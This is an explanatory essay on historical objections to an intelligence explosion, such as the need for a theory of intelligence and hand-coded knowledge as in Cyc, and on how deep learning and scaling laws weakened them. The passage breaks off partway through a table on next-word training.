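# Objections to an intelligence explosion that deep learning weakened

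## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion, and where do these objections attack it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the early 1960s, and for decades afterwards it drew more interest in popular books and internet forums than in universities. Many skeptics thought the process could never begin because machines would not reach human intelligence.

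Their reasons mostly date from before 2012, when deep learning, a way of training large neural networks on data, began to displace older approaches to AI. By late 2026, people who build such systems were studying the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, co-wrote *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, subtitled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

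### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

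Most of the argument follows from the definition. A machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines, so the open question is whether anyone can build one. Good's answer relied on cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. An earlier version of the argument, in Good (1962), starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the equivalent of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce the baby Newton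 and better. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good also opens the 1965 paper by saying that people need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design an ultraintelligent machine. Skeptics later turned this into an objection. But Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Its designers could do without a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would "largely take care of it" once they had chosen the right parameters. He thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

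### Chalmers's three premises

Good's version runs several claims together, which makes it hard to see what a skeptic has to deny. The philosopher David Chalmers pulled them apart. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorted machines into three grades. "AI", in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Most people now apply the word "AI" to much humbler software, so "human-level AI" is the safer name for the first grade. The argument then has three premises:

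1. **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long.
2. **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. The time limits are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers also defined intelligence by what a system does, so a skeptic can doubt that machines really think or feel without disputing any part of the argument.

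Chalmers gave two main arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom responded to the second argument that intelligence may evolve on very few planets, and anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of them. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that it evolves easily. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation to support the premise.

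These arguments suggest two routes to human-level AI, and Chalmers added two more:

- **Brain emulation:** simulating a brain neuron by neuron.
- **Artificial evolution:** breeding a population of programs through variation and selection.
- **Direct programming:** writing the program from scratch, perhaps together with a database of knowledge about the world.
- **Machine learning:** building an initial system and a learning algorithm, and letting exposure to the right environment do the rest.

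He doubted that direct programming would succeed, but he didn't rule out any of the other methods or single out machine learning as the most likely to work. He conceded that every path had "proved surprisingly difficult to date" and that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions that came to nothing. In his view, the main thing missing was the right algorithms, which nobody had come close to finding. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100.

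The extension premise depends on the method used to create human-level AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter. Machine learning looks extendible, since its designers can improve the learning algorithm or prolong the learning. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, AI+ should follow.

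Amplification is Good's loop broken into steps. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. If every system AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, enough steps will reach AI++. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

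### Where the objections fall

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to specify which premise they rejected. He got this from three of the seven outright skeptics among his commentators. The older objections are easy enough to place in his scheme:

| Objection | Premise at stake |
|---|---|
| Nobody can build human-level AI without first having a scientific theory of intelligence. | Equivalence |
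| A machine has only the knowledge that people write into it by hand, and there is far too much to write. | Equivalence |
| Only a full human-level intelligence can understand language, so language cannot be a stepping stone to one. | Equivalence |
| Machines cannot acquire common sense, the mass of everyday knowledge that people rarely state. | Equivalence |
| Perception and intuitive judgment are beyond machines, however well they calculate. | Equivalence |
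| Each AI system can do only the narrow task for which people built it. | Equivalence |
| AI systems are brittle and fail when a familiar task changes slightly. | Equivalence |
| Nobody can improve a system that they do not understand. | All three |

The last objection, that designers must understand what they improve, applies to more of the argument than the others because every step of the loop involves design. If it is right, people must understand a human-level system before they can extend it, and each later system must understand itself, or at least its successor, before it can continue. Igor Aleksander, one of the seven skeptics, held a strong form of this view, arguing that designing something more intelligent than a human requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of the mind. Chalmers answered that people could emulate a brain first and work out the theory afterwards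 by experimenting on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also reach intelligence by a path quite unlike the human one, in which case self-knowledge would not be needed.

The other seven are less decisive against equivalence than they look, for three reasons. The first is that a skeptic who argues that human-level AI is far off does not contradict a premise whose timescale is centuries. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes a well-known skeptical article that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote with Mark Greaves for MIT Technology Review. The article concludes that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, according to the AI Impacts summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Chalmers, who defended the explosion, had a similar timeline and did not expect human-level AI before about 2040.

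An objection may also block one route to AI and leave the others open. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known critic of early AI, denied that the brain works by following rules over symbols. His objection is evidence against direct programming, but not against a machine that works in some other way. Chalmers noted that Dreyfus himself allowed that the brain could be a different kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units.

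Finally, Chalmers observed that a system well below human intelligence overall could start the loop if it could design better systems. He thought programming was a plausible example of an ability that could improve itself. A system that could only design AI would be as narrow as the objection about narrowness describes, but it would still start the explosion. Chalmers did not rely on this possibility, since humans were the only clear example of a system able to begin the process.

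### Deep learning

According to the *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, by around the 1990s methods that manipulate symbols had given way to newer ones such as neural networks. Researchers found these more promising, partly because they were less brittle and learned more usefully from experience, but for some years the results fell short of that promise.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input might be a photograph, represented as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the brightnesses by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, for example replacing it with zero if it is negative. The results become the input to the next layer, and so on until the last layer gives an answer, such as the probability that the picture contains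 a dog. A network is called "deep" if it has many layers.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training improves them by reducing error. A formula called the loss, L, turns the gap between the network's answer and the right one into a single number. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program nudges each weight the other way:

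w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Repeating this update over millions of examples produces a network that answers well, often on inputs that weren't in its training data. People choose the network's layout, the data and the loss, but they don't write the rules for recognizing a dog. Whatever rules the network learns are spread across its weights. Good had imagined a cruder method, in which a connection that contributed to success would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and an idle connection would have a small chance of becoming weaker.

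The turning point came in 2012, when a deep network beat its rivals by a wide margin in the ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs. Larger networks and faster chips followed, and researchers applied the method to speech, games and text.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. The loss is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1, and about 0.7 if it was 0.5. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. A model trained this way will continue a document but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

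Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The system tries something and gets a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This works without a single right answer to copy. The score may come from human judgments of which reply is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In Chalmers's scheme, all of this is the machine learning route, and it is recognizably the route Good had in mind.

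### Refuted, weakened, relocated

Deep learning can affect an objection in more than one way, and its effect is easy to overstate. An objection is *refuted* when something it ruled out happens. This is the clearest result, but it requires an objection definite enough to be wrong. Good's own forecast, that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, was definite enough, and it turned out to be wrong.

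An objection is *weakened* when evidence makes it less probable without ruling it out. Suppose a skeptic gives an objection a probability of one half, then sees a result that is four times as likely if the objection is false as if it is true. The skeptic should lower the probability to one fifth. Evidence can also strengthen an objection. The run of failed methods before 2010 was, as Chalmers said, a reason for optimists to revise their beliefs, though it did not prove that the next method would fail.

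An objection is *relocated* when it turns out to be true of something other than what its author first claimed. Bowden's remark about making brains by the usual method is an early case. If Good was right about the costs, Bowden's point was sound for machines with ordinary human abilities but did not apply to a machine a little beyond that level. Relocated objections are the easiest to miscount, because a critic and a defender can both be honest when one says the point still stands and the other says it no longer rules out what it was meant to.

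## Does building smarter AI require a theory of intelligence?

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves thought so, and their 2011 article is the best-known statement of the view. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected a "singularity", the point at which machines far outstrip human intelligence, in about 2045. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, argued roughly as follows:

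1. Faster hardware is not enough. Running today's software at higher speed won't produce human-level AI, so somebody has to write much more capable software.
2. Writing that software requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. Scientists have barely begun to acquire this understanding, and a "complexity brake" slows them down.
4. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

The complexity brake is the tendency of natural systems to look more complicated the more closely scientists study them, so that each advance calls for more specialized knowledge and a bigger theory. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves used the brain as their main example. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their remark that understanding its neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more." They also argued that breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, which makes steady acceleration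 unlikely.

In AI Impacts' reconstruction of their argument, Allen and Greaves saw obstacles both to copying a brain without understanding it and to building something equivalent from scratch. A scan shows how the parts of a brain are arranged, but a working copy also needs a model of how each part behaves, and neuroscientists knew little about that. AI research looked far from building an equivalent from scratch and faced a complexity brake of its own. AI Impacts objected that these claims were too qualitative to support a date, because slow progress toward a distant goal may or may not take more than 34 years.

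Most of the argument depends on the second premise. If people can build the software without understanding intelligence, it hardly matters how slowly they come to understand it.

### Deutsch's missing idea

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, thought the missing understanding was philosophical. In an essay posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that human-level AI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, brains included. Yet he saw no progress in six decades, and wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming a human-level AI than Alan Turing would have been.

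Deutsch blamed a mistaken theory of knowledge. He thought people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, which they do by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses. He took this view from the philosopher Karl Popper. The editor's introduction to Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, summarizes it as the claim that theories are bold conjectures, which evidence can test but cannot supply.

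The forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* includes an example from the longer version of the 2012 essay. Deutsch had seen the year begin with "19" on thousands of consecutive days, and simple extrapolation would have predicted another "19". He wasn't surprised when the year began with "20" because he understood how calendars work. One commenter replied that the extrapolation fails only because it has so little data. The commenter argued that a program that had seen the whole sequence from 1900 to 1999 could work out how digits advance and would consider 2000 a plausible successor.

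Deutsch compared trying to build a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas to trying to cure infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours. Developers now build something close to such a machine when they train a language model on text and then by reinforcement, so his claim is unusually testable. He was more hopeful than Allen and Greaves about timing. He argued that whatever humans have and apes lack must fit into the small difference between their DNA, so a single idea might be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever."

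### The replies available at the time

Turing described a way around the second premise. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it, partly through reward and punishment. He hoped that a child's brain had little mechanism and a lot of blank space, which would make the first program fairly easy to write. He expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it but could still predict its behavior to some extent.

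Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected the experimenter to work faster than evolution, since a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would help.

Chalmers's argument from evolution supports the same reply, since natural selection produced intelligence without a theory of it. He listed several ways to resist the argument: evolution might have had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, needed an enormously complex history that nobody could repeat, or needed an enormous amount of luck. The last two possibilities are the most troublesome. In either case, a theory would be unnecessary in principle, but building intelligence without one would be infeasible because nobody can rerun hundreds of millions of years of animal life.

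Deutsch had a different objection to artificial evolution, quoted in the same forum discussion. Breeding programs until one can converse like a person requires a judge to score the candidates, and an automatic judge would already need the ability that the programmers are trying to create. A commenter answered that biological evolution managed without any such judge, and that a rough measure of progress might be enough. Language models later got past the difficulty in another way, by being scored in training on how well they predict the immense amount of text written by people who already had the ability.

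Kurzweil answered Allen the same month. He began by complaining, in a passage reproduced in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which had already dealt with the charge that software was "stuck in the mud." His main argument, according to the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), was that the brain's design contains too little information for every structure and circuit to be unique, as Allen had said. Such a design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, but Kurzweil estimated that the genome, which contains the design, holds only tens of millions. With about 100 trillion connections in the brain, each byte has to account for more than a million of them. He concluded that the brain repeats the same parts many times, including around a billion pattern recognizers in the cortex. Learning adds the rest of the information, as it could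 in a machine.

This shows that the design could be short, but a short design may still be hard to find. Kurzweil also conceded to Allen that people needed to understand how individual types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, and he expected this knowledge to guide AI design. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he came closer to what later happened. He described the brain's wiring as starting out partly random and then organizing itself through experience. He did not expect anyone to program intelligence link by link, as in Cyc, a huge hand-written store of everyday knowledge.

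Lincoln Cannon's reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), argued that scanners would eventually record brains in enough spatial and temporal detail for people to simulate them without knowing how they work. This remains untested because nobody has emulated a human brain.

### General methods and more computation

None of these replies came with a working machine. Such machines were built over the following decade, and in 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, tried to explain why. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while and then held them back. Eventually a general method that could use more computation overtook these programs. Sutton's two general methods were search and learning,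 and he drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton agreed with Allen and Greaves that the contents of minds are extremely complex. He thought this was a reason to stop looking for simple ways to describe them and instead build methods that can capture the complexity on their own.

He chose his examples after the fact, and people still had to invent the general methods. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, took ingenuity when researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. But they were trying to translate between languages with less training time, and they had no theory of human cognition to work from. The insight behind deep learning was mostly about how to make learning efficient.

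Researchers then measured what additional computation buys. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token (a piece of text). N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the network's weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is for finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

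We can use the formula to compare two models that DeepMind built. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla is a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the two models took similar amounts of computation to train: 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

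| Term | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for finite size, 406.4/N^0.34 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Penalty for finite data, 410.7/D^0.28 | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gopher gains a little from its size but loses more from its shortage of data. The difference of about 0.06 means that Chinchilla gives the correct next token about 6 percent more probability on average (in the geometric mean). Chinchilla did turn out to be the better model, answering about 67.5 percent of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 60 percent for Gopher.

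The exact coefficients are less certain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the data from a published graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, and found that the original estimates didn't fit the recovered data well. With their unrounded coefficients, the predicted losses are 1.97 and 2.00. Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap is less than half as large as with the original coefficients.

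### Predicting error without explaining intelligence

The formula has no terms for reasoning, grammar or memory, so someone could use it to plan a training run without any opinion about what intelligence is. For the same reason, it doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a loss of 1.94, or what loss would correspond to human-level AI. A model can reduce its loss by learning to spell or by learning to do arithmetic, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

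Kurzweil defended his law of accelerating returns by comparing it to thermodynamics, in which the behavior of a gas is predictable although the path of each particle is not. The comparison suits scaling laws better than Kurzweil's law, because they describe the performance of the software, which Allen and Greaves thought was the real difficulty. Their warning that Kurzweil's laws "work until they don't" also applies to scaling laws, since a curve fitted to past models can't guarantee that the next one will fall on it.

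*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Eric Michaud and colleagues, 2023) suggests a possible reason why the curves have this shape. In its account, networks learn many separate skills, starting with those most often needed for prediction. Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A network that has learned the first n skills makes its remaining errors on the rarer ones, whose total frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^a, the same form as the terms in the scaling law. Each skill may appear abruptly while the total error falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues reproduced this pattern in artificial tasks with known skills, but the skills of a real language model are much harder to separate and count.

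Other theoretical work has directly helped engineers. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out how to set up networks so that the best training settings, such as the step size, stay about the same as the network gets wider. Developers can then find good settings on a small model and use them for a large one. In one test, they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The search used about 7 percent as much compute as training the large model, and the result beat the published scores of a GPT-3 model of the same size. Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin attempted a broader theory in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), which uses methods from physics to calculate the behavior of wide networks and how it changes with depth.

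These are theories of training, and most of them came after the methods they describe were already working. They make capable systems cheaper to build, but none of them is the scientific account of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought had to come first. Their second premise is therefore much weaker than it was in 2011. It isn't refuted, because people still disagree about whether any existing system has reached human level, and a theory could still prove necessary to get there.

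### Proponents who expected to need insight

Like the skeptics, Good thought AI would require more understanding of the brain or of thought, but in 1965 he called for less than the complete theory that Allen and Greaves considered necessary. He proposed a "subassembly" theory, adapted from Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons form units of thought. Good expected it to explain only part of the first ultraintelligent machine's behavior, and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use to design their successors. He was right to bet on large neural networks, but his subassembly theory played no part in their success.

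Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most influential proponents of the idea of an intelligence explosion and of the view that it would be dangerous, had a much lower opinion of neural networks. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a 2008 blog post, he recalled a man who admired them because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how something works is a fact about the person's mind and not a reason to favor the method. He thought the hope of building intelligence without understanding it had repeatedly misled AI researchers.

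Yudkowsky had only partly changed his mind by late 2021, when he discussed the question in a long written exchange with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who expected more from existing methods. Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction of its abilities. But he didn't believe that a much larger version would perform at human level, and said he had specific ideas about how to get there that went beyond "Stack More Layers." He allowed that a later model might hold its own in debate with an economics professor by repeating points it had read, and still be unable to do science. He wanted to know whether it could make good points that no professor had made before.

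So the success of simple methods at large scale surprised people on both sides. It counts against an assumption they shared about how AI would develop, and those who predicted an explosion deserve no special credit for it.

### Will current methods stall?

A narrower version of the objection survives, which is that deep learning has come a long way without a theory of intelligence but will stop short of human level until someone finds new principles. Its most prominent defender is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He has said for years that language models cannot reach human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what a child or an animal learns by watching the world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that would learn from video and other sensory data. It would predict the important features of what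 happens next, rather than every pixel, and use those predictions to plan.

LeCun's view differs greatly from Allen and Greaves's. His system would itself consist of neural networks that learn by reducing error. If he is right, language models will stall and engineers will need a better design, which they might find by experiment.

LeCun has also given a short mathematical argument against models that generate one token at a time. He assumes that each token independently has a probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

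The formula is correct, but its assumptions fit recent models badly. From 2024 onward, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models often notice a mistake and go back, so an early error need not ruin the answer. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that such a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit. The developers had added more training and more computation to plain text prediction, which required no new theory of thought. A defender of LeCun can fairly point out that these additions were substantial and that mathematics is unusually easy to check.

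In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models imitate what people say, have no real goal, and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He suspected that they would become another example of the pattern he described in *The Bitter Lesson*, because they depend on human knowledge and systems that learn from experience might overtake them. His worry that language models contain too much human understanding differs from the objection of Allen and Greaves, who thought that programmers had too little to put in.

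Deutsch's version is harder to test, because a critic can always say that a result isn't a new explanation. The forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* applies his view to language models. It argues that they "remix" their training data and won't originate a theory, however large they become, until philosophers work out how people create knowledge.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a method of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The procedure has much in common with Popper's conjecture and criticism, though people wrote the tests that served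 as criticism. The multiplication method was not in the training data, so "remix" is a poor description of it.

In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems, number 728, more or less autonomously. He knew of no earlier solution in the literature, but he warned that these problems vary greatly in difficulty. Still, a new proof explains why something is true, which is close to what Deutsch said such machines could not produce. It also meets Yudkowsky's demand for a point that no professor had made. But Erdős supplied the question, and Deutsch could reasonably ask for a machine that finds its own problem and invents the theory that solves it.

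## Does a machine's knowledge have to be written in by hand?

People may be able to build a machine without a theory of intelligence, but the machine still needs knowledge. In the 1970s and 1980s, the only proven method was to type it in. The leading AI programs were expert systems, which imitated specialists by applying a large set of rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used about 600 rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics.

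The rules came from interviews in which a "knowledge engineer" asked a specialist how they reached a decision, wrote the answer down as a rule, tried it on real cases and came back to ask about the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, believed that an expert system's power comes more from its knowledge than from its method of reasoning. The slow interviews were therefore the main obstacle to progress, a problem he called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

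One reason for the slowness is that a rule can sound complete when it isn't. Here is a simplified example:

IF the patient has reddish spots, THEN the patient probably has measles.

A doctor who gave a rule for diagnosing measles from reddish spots would soon add that it doesn't apply to vaccinated patients, though the vaccine occasionally fails. The spots could also be chickenpox or a reaction to a new antibiotic. Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford AI researcher, worried about exceptions that are too obvious to mention. For example, a medical program given a description of the reddish spots on a rusty car may diagnose measles, because no doctor would think to say that the rule doesn't apply to cars and no interviewer would think to ask.

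Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had already explained why interviews might miss so much. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people know more than they can tell. We can recognize a friend's face among a thousand others but can't say how. He also gave the example of a cyclist, who starts to tip over and steers into the fall. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't help anyone to ride.

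Feigenbaum's bottleneck is a matter of cost, so more money might overcome it. The problem Polanyi raised is harder to solve, because paying specialists more won't get them to state a rule they have never put into words. If both were right and machines had no other source of knowledge, an AI system could improve only as fast as people could write down what they know, and only in the areas they could describe.

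### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat and Mary Shepherd began work on Cyc, the hand-written store of everyday knowledge that Kurzweil later contrasted with his own approach. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) described it as an expert system whose specialty is everyday life. Its staff entered facts that encyclopedias don't print, such as that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

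Lenat thought a program could not start by learning these facts from text, because it would already need such knowledge to understand the text. For example, Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so anyone translating a story about making tea into Japanese has to know that the water is cold when it goes into the kettle and hot when it comes out. He planned to enter about a million facts into Cyc by hand, so that it would know enough to learn the rest by reading and, eventually, by running its own experiments.

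Cyc stores its facts as statements in formal logic, and an inference program chains these statements together. A statement about eating is, roughly, "for every person x and time t, if x is eating at t, then x is awake at t". Exceptions took more work. You can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, yet a surgeon may see the heart, and nobody can see either in total darkness. At first the staff gave each statement a numerical certainty, as MYCIN's builders had. This became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so they switched to treating a statement as true by default within a particular context. When statements conflict, Cyc weighs the arguments for and against.

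By 1995 the staff had spent about 100 person-years entering about a million statements, which used 100,000 basic concepts. They averaged about 10,000 statements per person-year, or 40 per working day. Lenat later estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes, including interviews and testing. At that pace one person could enter only about 1,500 rules a year, so many of the million statements were probably quick entries such as "Surgeons are doctors." In 2001 he guessed that a typical person knows about 100 million such things. Entering them all at the staff's average rate through 1995 would take about 10,000 person-years.

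According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, the project had produced 30 million rules after 40 years, using 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is 15,000 rules per person-year and just under $7 per rule, so the staff had become only modestly faster.

Cyc produced working software. Early prototypes searched for captioned images and checked personnel records for absurdities, such as an employee hired before birth. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company selling the technology described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request in English and get a list of candidates, with a chain of logical reasoning for each choice. But ordinary expert systems and databases can do much of this, and Cyc never began to learn by reading on the scale that Lenat had predicted, first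 for the mid-1990s and then for the following decade.

### Content or architecture?

Cyc's slow progress could mean either that it needed more facts or that facts in this form were useless. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years in AI research, argued over the two explanations on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the whole exchange.

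Both men admired Eurisko, a program Lenat wrote before Cyc, which could revise its own rules of thumb. It improved for a while, then ran out of useful changes. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and that AI researchers overrated architecture, the design of the system that does the thinking. Hanson found this plausible. In a post titled "I Heart Cyc", he argued that if knowledge matters as much as Lenat thought, anyone running a serious AI project would want to import Cyc's, since nothing else matched its size and scope.

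Yudkowsky thought Cyc held almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a random string of letters and seeing what the system could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, would play as well as before. Cyc might still count, but its statements about Paris or surgeons would be empty, because their apparent meaning came from the people reading them. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of the knowledge conversation requires.

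By 2011, Yudkowsky considered the approach "incrementally more and more falsified", because Cyc was supposed to take off once it had enough knowledge, and it hadn't. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much would be enough. Yudkowsky then argued that Hanson had to show both that an AI system needs a great deal of content and that there is no master trick for acquiring it. He thought learning and science were both such tricks.

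In a post after the debate, Hanson conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast and that Lenat might have sought "the wrong content or format". He continued to think that content mattered more than architecture.

The answer greatly affected how suddenly an explosion could happen. Hanson put the probability that one hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. If competence consists of countless separate pieces of knowledge, many people in many places have to gather them. Rivals also pick up each other's knowledge, so no single system gets far ahead. Yudkowsky expected a system with a better design to learn faster than everyone else combined. He said it wouldn't need to go through college because it could download what it needed from the internet.

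Hanson similarly argued that the more modules a mind has, the less it gains from improving any one of them, according to Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes on a conversation with him. If a task takes equal time in each of 100 modules, making one infinitely fast would cut the total time by only 1 percent. In *How Different AGI Software*, he compared broadly capable AI to a nation, which grows more steadily than a firm because it combines the work of many teams.

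### How predicting the next word stores facts

Language models gave machines another way to acquire knowledge. The training described earlier contains no step in which anyone enters a fact. Suppose that the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and the model has reached the last word:

1. The network receives "The capital of France is" and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 of them.
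2. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of "Paris".
4. The training program works out how the loss depends on each score. For "Paris" the rate of change is p − 1, and for any other token it is that token's own probability.
5. It traces these rates back through the layers and adjusts the weights, making "Paris" more likely in this context and the alternatives less likely.

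An untrained model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, which is a loss of 10.8. The table compares this with invented but plausible figures for a trained model, and treats each word as one token.

| Word to predict | Loss before training | Probability after training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 10.8 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
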